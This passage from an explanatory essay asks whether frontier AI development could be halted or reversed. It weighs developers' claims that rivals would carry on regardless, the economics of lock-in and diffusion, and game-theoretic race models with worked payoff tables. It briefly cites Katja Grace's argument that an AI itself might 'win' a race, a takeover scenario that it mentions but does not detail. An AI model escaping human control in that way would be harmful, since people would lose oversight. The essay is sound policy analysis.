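# Can AI capability be reversed? The claim that halting one developer would not remove the technology, and what follows for governing frontier developers

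## What the claim says and what it assumes

Many people who build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) believe that nobody can now undo it. They reason that too many people know how to build advanced AI, so if one company stopped, others would soon build something similar. Whether they are right affects what a government can expect to gain by stopping a company, and what a company that fears its own technology ought to do. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

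Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the clearest statement of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself once someone combines the right data with enough computation. If one company declined to build it, its rivals would do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democratic countries stopped, whether by agreement or under a law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Amodei sees no way of persuading them to stop, because the economic and military gains would be enormous and no mechanism exists to enforce a halt.

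OpenAI had published an earlier version of the claim in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, by which they meant AI far beyond even human-level systems. They argued that the benefits were large, the cost of building it was falling every year, the number of builders was growing rapidly, and technology was already heading in that direction. They thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail.

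### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. A training program sets the weights by running examples through the network and adjusting them slightly whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. The finished model is essentially a very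 large file of weights, around which the developer then builds a product.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. Models improve fairly predictably as compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow). This regularity is a large part of why Amodei can call the formula simple. But the ingredients are hard to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the work requires specialised staff as well as chips. The formula is also simple only in outline. The report notes that outsiders know little about how companies build most of the advanced models, partly because the companies guard trade secrets.

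Producing a model's weights, its trained parameters, is expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing, so whether a model can be withdrawn depends largely on who holds them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never recall an open one. Most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, however, so whoever downloads the model gets a working product without full instructions for making the next one.

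Capability also spreads through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The technique works even when the stronger model's weights are secret, because it requires only the outputs. But because distillation depends on a stronger model, it cannot by itself improve the best models.

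In economics, a general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples, and many writers include AI. The term is easy to confuse with "general-purpose AI", which only means a model that can do many kinds of task.

### What there is to reverse

"AI" in "AI cannot be reversed" can mean at least four things, and the claim is much easier to defend for some than for others.

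One part of the technology is the knowledge of how to build it. That knowledge is in published papers, in code and in the heads of many engineers, so no government could erase it by closing a company. It might still fade if nobody used it, because part of any craft is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and personal contact and never fully write down. But that would take a long halt across the whole field.

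Whether a developer can withdraw copies it has already released depends on how it released them. It cannot recall open weights. A closed model runs on machines that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can switch it off unless someone has stolen the weights. Even with open weights, people who have a copy may not be able to use it. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and modifying the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, which keeps the ability to misuse them mostly with well-resourced groups.

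People and organisations across the economy keep using AI because they are used to it and depend on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of users at almost a billion in February 2026. A government could in principle order firms and hospitals to give AI up, but obeying becomes harder as they reorganise their work around it. The comparison with electricity is strongest for this kind of dependence.

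Each new generation of frontier models needs new training runs, and somebody must commit the chips, electricity and money in advance. Preventing a run doesn't require anyone to forget a method or give back a copy. Proposals to halt a frontier developer are nearly always about these future runs, but much of the intuitive appeal of "you can't put it back" comes from existing knowledge and openly available copies. Even if neither can be recalled, that is little evidence about whether anyone will train the next model.

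### Removed, stopped or slowed

The claim also has three versions of increasing strength. The mildest is that nobody can remove AI from the world, since the knowledge, the openly available copies and most of the use will remain. A stronger version is that nobody can stop it, and the frontier will keep advancing whatever companies and governments decide. The strongest is that nobody can even slow it. A person can consistently accept the milder versions and reject the strongest, as several people who make the claim do.

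The three OpenAI founders, for example, called stopping superintelligence risky and difficult, but in the same text they treated slowing its development as at least worth attempting. They suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They also proposed an international authority, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, that could inspect and restrict any effort above a certain threshold of capability or compute. They thought tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that this could work.

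Amodei's January passage goes further and rules out substantial slowing too, but Amodei sees a path to a "slight moderation", in which democracies deny autocracies the chips and chip-making machines that powerful AI requires. The delay would give democracies time to build more carefully. A footnote limits it to a few years, because the autocracies will eventually make their own chips. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei was calling outright for a slower pace, though *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still described stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a stop would be good if it could happen is a separate question, and evidence that rivals would carry on does not settle it.

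In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the January passage. He complained that Amodei says others will go ahead regardless but never discusses building the capacity to slow down or intervene if the situation calls for it. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Governments could remedy the lack of an enforcement mechanism in early 2026 by creating treaties and agencies, whereas they cannot change the simplicity of the formula.

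### The argument in four premises

Consider a unilateral halt, in which one developer stops frontier development whatever the others do. For the halt to change nothing, all of the following would have to be true:

1. People outside the halted company know the method.
2. Some of them have the means to use it: chips, data, staff and money.
3. They have a motive to go on, and nobody prevents them.
4. They would arrive soon, and with a similar result.

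If all four premises hold, other developers replace the halted one and do what it would have done. The premises are independent enough that each needs its own kind of evidence.

Evidence on whether knowledge of the method would remain after one developer halted comes from the published literature, independent teams' reproductions of one another's results, and past technologies whose makers lost the skill. The literature broadly supports the premise that it would remain. Trade secrecy makes the details harder to judge, and open-weight releases support the premise less than one might expect because many omit the training data and pipeline.

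Whether other developers have the means to continue depends on who owns the chips, what a training run costs, and who can raise the money. Amodei's own proposal to withhold chips from authoritarian states depends on this too. If withholding chips can hold those states back for a few years, they could not "simply keep going" at their old pace, and the premise is false for them until their own chip industry catches up.

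Falling costs work in the opposite direction, but their effect is easy to misread. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expected any capability that is expensive now to become about ten times cheaper within roughly twelve months. That forecast is about how quickly smaller companies can afford last year's frontier capabilities. The number of companies that can do so may grow even if few can afford next year's. Ball, a policy researcher, holds that absolute control over all AI development is out of reach because the ability to develop AI spreads to small actors whom the state can barely see, but that frontier development is comparatively easy for the state to monitor because so few firms do it.

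Evidence about motive comes from investment, revenue, government strategy, developers' own statements, and historical cases in which rivals could have gone ahead and chose not to. But motives depend on what others do. If the leader stopped, a company that races mainly for fear of coming second might slow down, or it might equally see a chance to take the leader's customers. Researchers can use formal models of races to work out which response to expect under given assumptions, though those assumptions still need to be checked.

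The fourth premise is the easiest to measure. Capability lag is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. Suppose the leader would reach some level at time *t* and the runner-up at *t* + *L*. If the leader halts and nothing else changes, that capability first appears at *t* + *L*, a delay of *L*. "Nearly as fast" then means that *L* is small.

Other things probably would change, and they could either shorten or lengthen *L*. The halted company's staff, customers and chips might move to its rivals, which would shorten *L*. But if the rivals had been learning from the leader's publications and distilling its models, they would lose that help and *L* would grow. Measured lags between existing developers cannot distinguish these effects, because the leader was still operating when the lags were measured. Cases in which a company withheld a model, or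 a government stopped one, are closer to a test of what a halt would do.

Whether other developers would reach "a similar result" is a separate question from how soon they would reach it. Two models with the same scores can differ in how well they resist misuse and how reliably they do what people ask, so halting a careful developer differs from halting a careless one, even if others would catch up equally quickly in both cases.

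Amodei makes the argument twice, once for a single company and once for all the companies in democratic countries, and the premises can hold in one case and fail in the other. Rivals in the same country can buy the same chips and hire the same people, which makes replacement likely. But they are also subject to the same laws, and if a statute binds all of them, the third premise no longer holds domestically. That leaves only foreign developers to consider, and for them the argument depends mainly on access to chips. Amodei accepts something like this when he says that a common legal framework can handle the race among companies within democracies.

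### The two conclusions

The first of the two conclusions people usually draw is that halting a single developer achieves nothing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no one company could slow development without regulation. The premises imply only that a halt achieves little: a delay of *L*, plus any difference between the halted developer's models and those that replace them. Whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile depends on what safety researchers and lawmakers could do in that time, and on the halt's downsides.

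The other conclusion is that careful developers should stay at the frontier. Anthropic states it most briefly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic calls its own existence a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

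The same reasoning now shapes company policy. Earlier versions of Anthropic's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, identifies a collective action problem as the main justification, because total risk depends on every frontier developer. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It has also kept a set of commitments that apply when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, so its objection is to acting alone.

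The four premises do not establish this second conclusion. If they are all true, careless developers will reach the frontier whether or not a careful one is there. The careful company's safety research does not help much if nobody else uses it. Its presence lowers the total risk only if it changes what the others do, or perhaps if its own models help defend people against the others' models, a possibility that Amodei also raises. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that leaders influence the rest.

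Amodei calls this influence the "race to the top". His theory is that a leading developer's safety practices spread to its competitors through hiring, customers and regulation. In the November essay, he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Ball, writing from outside the companies, expects something similar because frontier firms lead in capability, market share and resources, so the standards they adopt are likely to become a benchmark for the industry. Ball's claim is a prediction, however, and Amodei has an interest in defending his company. Better evidence would show which practices rivals copied, whether they kept them when doing so became expensive, and whether they would have adopted them anyway.

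The two conclusions are in some tension. If a halt achieves nothing, a leading developer is replaceable, but the case for staying at the frontier depends on that developer being influential. Both could be true if the developer influenced its rivals' safety practices but not their capabilities. Amodei does not claim that its influence is limited in this way. According to the November essay, a leader does more to raise others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that stopped would slow the field somewhat, and the fourth premise is weaker than the January passage suggests. A careful developer that stays in front would then have to show that the improvement in its rivals' safety outweighs the effect of speeding up their progress.

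## What the economics of general-purpose technologies implies about reversal

People who think AI is here to stay often compare it with electricity. The economic theory of such general-purpose technologies explains well why societies that adopt one do not give it up. But the theory is mainly about the people who use a technology, so it isn't obvious whether it applies to a halt to new training runs.

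### How a technology becomes hard to give up

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard criteria for a general-purpose technology in 1995. Such a technology is widely used, keeps improving (which lowers users' costs), and prompts further invention in the sectors that use it, an effect they called innovational complementarity.

A general-purpose technology and the inventions an industry builds around it are complements if improving the technology increases what the industry gains from further inventions, and those inventions increase what it gains from a better technology. So when a supplier improves the technology, the industry has more reason to develop products and processes that use it. Those inventions raise the industry's demand for the technology, which gives the supplier a reason to improve it again. This loop can run slowly because a supplier cannot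 charge users for everything they gain, and an industry that invents a new use gets only part of the resulting benefit. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg therefore expected both sides to invest too little.

Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners had to arrange the machines, and often the building, around the shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, recounts how American manufacturers moved from shafts to electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Many began by replacing the engine with a large motor and keeping the shafts. Others used "group drive", with one motor for each cluster of machines. Owners could remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and lay out machines in the order of the work only when they adopted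 "unit drive", with a motor on every machine. Devine considers the energy they saved less important than the extra output they got from the same capital and labour.

The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, used this history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and the large gains in productivity came only in the early 1920s. Owners with a serviceable steam plant had little reason to scrap it, and engineers had to learn how to design a factory for motors. Most owners could easily have returned to steam in 1899 because they had barely begun to use electric motors, but by 1930 they would have had to replace much of the building as well as the motors.

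Technologies can also become hard to leave simply because other people have adopted them. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people choose it. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), two equally common types of adopter arrive in random order. Each adopter picks whichever technology benefits them more at that moment. The benefit is a fixed amount, reflecting the adopter's own preference, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who have already adopted that technology.

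Suppose the bonus is 1 for each earlier adopter. Half the firms lean towards technology A, getting 12 from it and 8 from B before any bonus. The other half lean towards B, with the numbers reversed. At first every firm follows its own preference. But suppose that 15 of the first 25 firms to arrive happen to lean towards A. The next firm that leans towards B would get 8 + 15 = 23 from A and only 12 + 10 = 22 from B, so it chooses A, and so does every firm after it.

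| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | What A pays a firm that leans towards B | What B pays it | Subsidy that would win it for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | none |
| 15 | 10 | 23 | 22 | more than 1 |
| 115 | 10 | 123 | 22 | more than 101 |

This is lock-in. A small subsidy would have tipped the market at the 26th firm, but a hundred firms later the government would have to pay a hundred times as much per firm. Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change a locked-in outcome, and that the winning technology may not be the better one. The bonus may come from experience, as users discover faults and makers fix them, or from the network of other users. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railways, where a track gauge becomes more valuable as more connecting lines use it.

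Lock-in is weaker than irreversibility. One of Arthur's illustrations is an island where drivers must settle on one side of the road. Paying individual drivers to change sides would achieve nothing, but a law that binds all of them on the same day can work, as it did when Sweden switched from left to right in 1967. In Arthur's model, A and B are both new technologies competing to replace an old one, so lock-in determines which of them wins, not whether people could have done without either. Arthur also assumes that both technologies are open to everyone, and notes that trade secrets and patents break this assumption. It also fails for frontier models that a developer keeps on its own servers.

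### Whether AI meets the criteria

Continued improvement is the easiest criterion to check, and AI clearly meets it. In 2023, when few firms had tried language models, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published an influential estimate that the models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers. AI now has so many users that nobody needs lists of tasks to infer how widely it has spread. But the number of users is poor evidence of how much AI has changed their work. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email has changed much less than a factory owner who installed unit drive.

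There are clear examples of further invention in software. Arvind Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* traces a path from language models to code editors built on them, and then to individuals who use those editors to make simple apps for themselves. The effects are hard to see in the economy as a whole. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, cite the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American data: economic growth is about average, unemployment is below 5 percent, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

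Thompson considers this consistent with a normal general-purpose technology, and the example of electricity supports that reading, since electric motors had done little for productivity by 1899. But a technology that never became very important would produce the same figures. Better evidence would come from firms that have reorganised their work around AI so thoroughly that they would have to rebuild it to stop using AI. If few firms have done this, withdrawing AI from the economy would still be fairly cheap, but it would become more expensive each year.

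### Two accounts of diffusion

The company that invents the best version of a technology may matter less than its prominence suggests if what matters is how the technology spreads. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made this case to a US Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). Ding distinguishes a country's ability to produce breakthroughs first (innovation capacity) from its ability to spread them through the economy (diffusion capacity), and argues that diffusion capacity is often the better guide to long-run growth. Ding cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity increases in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. Analysts overestimated the Soviet Union because they looked mainly at its breakthroughs after the Second World War.

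Ding then sorted the indicators in a 2020 global innovation index into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. The result depends partly on how Ding sorted the indicators, and the figures predate the current AI boom. In a December 2025 interview in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?*, Ding applied the same thesis to the rivalry over AI.

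On this account, a single developer matters little to a country's economic prospects. If the leading American company stopped training new models and another reached the same capability some months later, the country would lose little growth, because businesses take much longer than that to absorb a new model. Ding also told the senators that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water". Part of that argument is now out of date, since in 2023 Ding put Chinese language models years behind, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan now think that rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. The argument about diffusion does not depend on the size of that gap. However, Ding states plainly that it concerns economic growth and has less bearing on military power, where being first may matter more.

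Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" reaches a similar view of the economics through a different argument. In their account, a new method must first become a useful product, then people must start using it, and finally organisations must adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if language models keep improving quickly. Hospital tools for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, have often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took longer than expected because there are so many unusual situations on the road.

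A more capable model speeds up only the earliest part of this process. If the rest takes decades, delaying a frontier developer's next model from March to September would make little economic difference. Slow diffusion therefore implies that a short halt would cost the economy little, even though people usually cite it as a reason not to worry about AI, and so as a reason not to halt anyone.

Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The dangers that lead people to propose a halt therefore depend on how soon others obtain the capability. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that holding back the most capable models would delay this by a few months at most, because the techniques are well known and open-weight models are close behind. They would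 rather put the effort into strengthening society's defences. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. Whether advanced chips come close to being one depends on how few companies make and own them.

The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a technology's impact can be gradual at first even if the technology is not continuous with earlier ones. The objection is sound, because we would expect slow early adoption both from a technology like electricity and from one that later speeds up its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but AI systems might do some of the work of adapting an organisation to AI. If they did, adoption could take less time than the decades expected in this account, and each new frontier model would matter more to the economy.

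### Whether someone would build it anyway

Some people hold the stronger view that the choices of companies and governments hardly matter because useful technologies get built regardless. This is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows a course of its own and society has to adapt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gave a careful version of it called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". Bostrom argues that even if nobody pursues a technology directly, general advances in instruments and understanding eventually make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

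Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, no matter how long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even as the rest of science continued. A permanent, successful ban on some form of AI would be an example of the second case.

The condition that development not cease refers to science and technology as a whole. It would still be met during a worldwide halt to frontier training, since people would go on designing chips and studying mathematics and the brain. The conjecture, if true, is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent advanced AI forever, but hardly a problem for anyone who wants to delay it by five or even fifty years, because it doesn't specify when a technology will arrive. For the same reason, it cannot support Amodei's claim that rivals would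 build the technology "nearly as fast".

Bostrom accepts that decisions about research funding can bring some capabilities forward, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Many supporters of a pause care most about this order, because they want reliable safeguards to exist before the capability that needs them. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability without using it.

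The conjecture doesn't explain why anyone would hurry, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested a mechanism in 2015, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Groups compete for wealth and security, and those that adopt technologies which make them richer or stronger tend to outgrow the others, defeat them, or push them into imitation. Over time, the technologies that confer power spread, whatever any particular society would have preferred. Dafoe treats this as a matter of scale. People can make real choices in one laboratory over a few years even as competition among many states narrows the outcomes over centuries.

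A halt of one developer for a year or two is at the small end of that scale. Competition selects by putting those who fall behind at a disadvantage, and a state that gets a capability six months late may lose little. An agreement that the main rivals trust would also weaken the pressure by making competition less intense. States or scientists have chosen to restrain several past technologies, which suggests that this can happen. Competition also favours technologies that benefit whoever adopts them. An AI that its developer could not control would give the developer no advantage, although competitors might find that out too late.

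If Ding is right that countries grow rich by spreading AI, economic competition rewards the countries that use it widely, and they can do that with year-old models. The pressure to train the best model would then come mostly from military rivalry, competition between companies for customers, and governments' beliefs about the race. Those beliefs can drive a race even if they are mistaken.

### From "general-purpose" to "irreversible"

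Economic theory gives good reason to expect that people will keep using AI. A firm that has redesigned its work around a technology would lose that investment by going back, and under increasing returns it would also lose the benefit of using the same technology as everyone else. Neither loss occurs when a developer stops training new models but keeps running the existing ones. In Arthur's model, an adopter's payoff is fixed when it chooses and later improvements do not change it, so users would have just as much reason to stay with a technology that had stopped improving. If technology A stopped improving after the 125th firm in the example, the next firm that leans towards B would still get 123 from A and 22 from B.

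Of the criteria for a general-purpose technology, only continued improvement concerns the next model. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, improvement happens because it is profitable, and somebody has to decide on each investment. A government can change how profitable the investment is, or forbid it. People who favour public subsidies for AI research already accept that policy can speed up development, and it would be odd to deny that it can also slow it down. Drug regulators, for example, slow the pharmaceutical industry, while the knowledge of how to make medicines remains.

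Stopping improvement would still make patients wait longer for treatments that better models might have helped to find, and companies that had invested in the expectation of them would lose money. But these are mostly missed or delayed gains, and a government that forgoes a gain is in a different position from one that orders hospitals to give up a tool they rely on.

The theory does bear on the next model through the demand for it. As more industries build products around AI, a better model becomes worth more to whoever can supply it, and the revenue helps to pay for the training. If one company halts, that demand remains, and its customers can turn to its rivals, who then have more money and more reason to continue. This supports the premise that others would have a motive.

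## Models of what happens when one developer stops

If one company halts and its rivals have a motive to carry on, they will probably still build whatever it was about to build. Even a simple model can show which quantities determine the length of the delay, though no model can predict the length itself. People who argue about unilateral halts often disagree because they assume different values for these quantities.

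### A replacement model

As a hypothetical example, suppose the leading developer would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months, and its nearest follower is 4 months behind. If the leader stops permanently today and the follower keeps the same pace, the capability arrives in 28 months, a delay of 4 months.

But a follower that had relied on the leader's work might slow down. At 80 percent of its old pace, its remaining 28 months of work would take 28 ÷ 0.8 = 35 months, a delay of 11 months. That slightly overstates the effect, because the follower could keep copying the leader's existing models until it caught up with them. If it slows down only after catching up, which takes 4 months, it arrives after 34 months.

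The follower might instead speed up if it gained the leader's staff and customers. If the leader is *T* months from the capability, the follower is *L* months behind, and the follower's pace is multiplied by *r*, stopping the leader delays the capability by (*T* + *L*)/*r* − *T* months.

| Follower's pace after the halt | Delay if the leader stops 24 months before the capability | Delay if it stops 6 months before |
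|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 6.5 months |
| 100% | 4 months | 4 months |
| 125% | −1.6 months (it arrives sooner) | 2 months |

If the follower's pace doesn't change, the delay is the same no matter when the leader stops. If the follower speeds up or slows down, the effect is larger when the leader stops early, because the follower has more work left to do at the new pace. A leader that stops 24 months before it would have reached the capability brings the capability forward if the follower speeds up by more than about 17 percent as a result. So a short lag between developers is not enough to show that a halt achieves little.

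The effect of a halt also depends on who builds the capability. Suppose the leader would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and the follower, being less careful, a 15 percent chance. The halt then lowers the total risk only if the extra time cuts the follower's risk by more than a third. Safety research and other preparations would have to reduce that risk by about 10 percent a month if the delay is 4 months, but by less than 4 percent a month if it is 11 months.

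A leader can also pause and then resume. If it stops for 2 months, it reaches the capability after 26 months, still first but with half its lead gone. People describe this as a developer "burning its lead".

### Why competitors take risks

The replacement model treats each developer's caution as fixed, but competition may change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be.

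In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The "enmity" *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

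Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. At a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose *s* = μ/(*en*), or total safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams lowers this number because a team that trims its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, but bears the extra risk only in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams, there are fewer of those cases.

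When every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s* and the enmity between teams is *e*. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. With a gap of 0.3 and maximal enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level it can choose without being overtaken.

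The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In this model, adding competitors or information usually makes the race more dangerous. But when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the danger because a weak team that took large risks is less likely to win. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity is low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

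If a random team leaves, going from three teams to two lowers the risk in every row. If everyone's capability is known and the leader leaves, the relevant gap becomes the one between the old second and third teams. With capabilities drawn at random in this way, that gap is on average as large as the one between the old first and second teams, and the chance of disaster stays at 53 percent. The second team would reduce the risk more by leaving, because the leader could then be more careful.

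However, the model does not represent when the AI is built. Some team always builds it, and a halt cannot give anyone more time for safety research. All the teams also have the same motives, so none is more careful by nature than the others. We therefore can't use the model to decide whether a conscientious company should stay in the race, though it does suggest that such a company will find it hard to remain careful with a rival close behind.

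### Whether racing pays

*The Selfish Moratorium* quotes the American Enterprise Institute's 2025 warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", a typical argument that rivals would not follow a developer that stopped. In game theory, this is usually a claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon adopted this framing in the title of their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

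Whether AI fits this description depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build a very powerful system. If neither builds it, both get 0. The first to succeed gets 10 and the other gets −10, and a disaster subtracts 100 from each developer's payoff. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. With a 5 percent chance of disaster, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

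| 5% chance of disaster | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| **A builds** | 4.5, −14.5 | −5, −5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by building whatever B does. If B stops, A gets 4.5 by building and 0 by stopping. If B builds, A gets −5 by building and −14.5 by stopping. If the chance of disaster rises to 20 percent, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

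| 20% chance of disaster | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| **A builds** | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

Now A wants to stop if B stops, but still wants to build if B builds, which makes this a coordination game. An agreement to stop is stable because neither developer gains by breaking it, but both building is also stable. With these payoffs, the game becomes a coordination game at a risk of about 9 percent, or at a lower risk if a disaster is worse relative to the prize.

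Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly conclude that racing to superintelligence is not always a country's best strategy, and that under some conditions a selfish country would favour a moratorium. In the coordination game, the countries mainly need a way to check on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma they also need penalties, because each would cheat even if it were certain the other was complying.

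Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, took the argument further in TIME in 2023. Whoever gets ahead in an ordinary arms race can win, but Grace argued that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, in which case hurrying could be a mistake even for someone who cares only about themselves. Grace compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, thinking that Bob might sprint too and would be less careful.

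The second table assumes a 20 percent chance of disaster whether one developer builds or both do. This leaves out how much the danger grows when another party speeds up, which matters to Grace. If racing makes both developers cut corners, the chance of disaster will be higher when both build. A developer that stops while its rival continues gets −28. If a two-way race carries more than a 28 percent risk of disaster, stopping is better than joining, even if the rival never stops.

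That is a large increase in risk to attribute to one more competitor, and I doubt most developers would believe they add that much. Their beliefs matter a great deal because a developer that puts the risk at 2 percent will race, while a rival that puts it at 20 percent will look for a partner to stop with. Grace also points out that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune can gain more from winning than most people would. They may also give less weight to harm to others, and both differences bring the game closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

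### "If I don't, someone else will"

Some people think a developer should refuse to build a dangerous system even if a rival would build it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the opposite view in a 1975 symposium with M. J. Scott-Taggart, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else will do it anyway from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter.

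Glover answered the second excuse with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if the share is too small for any one victim to feel.

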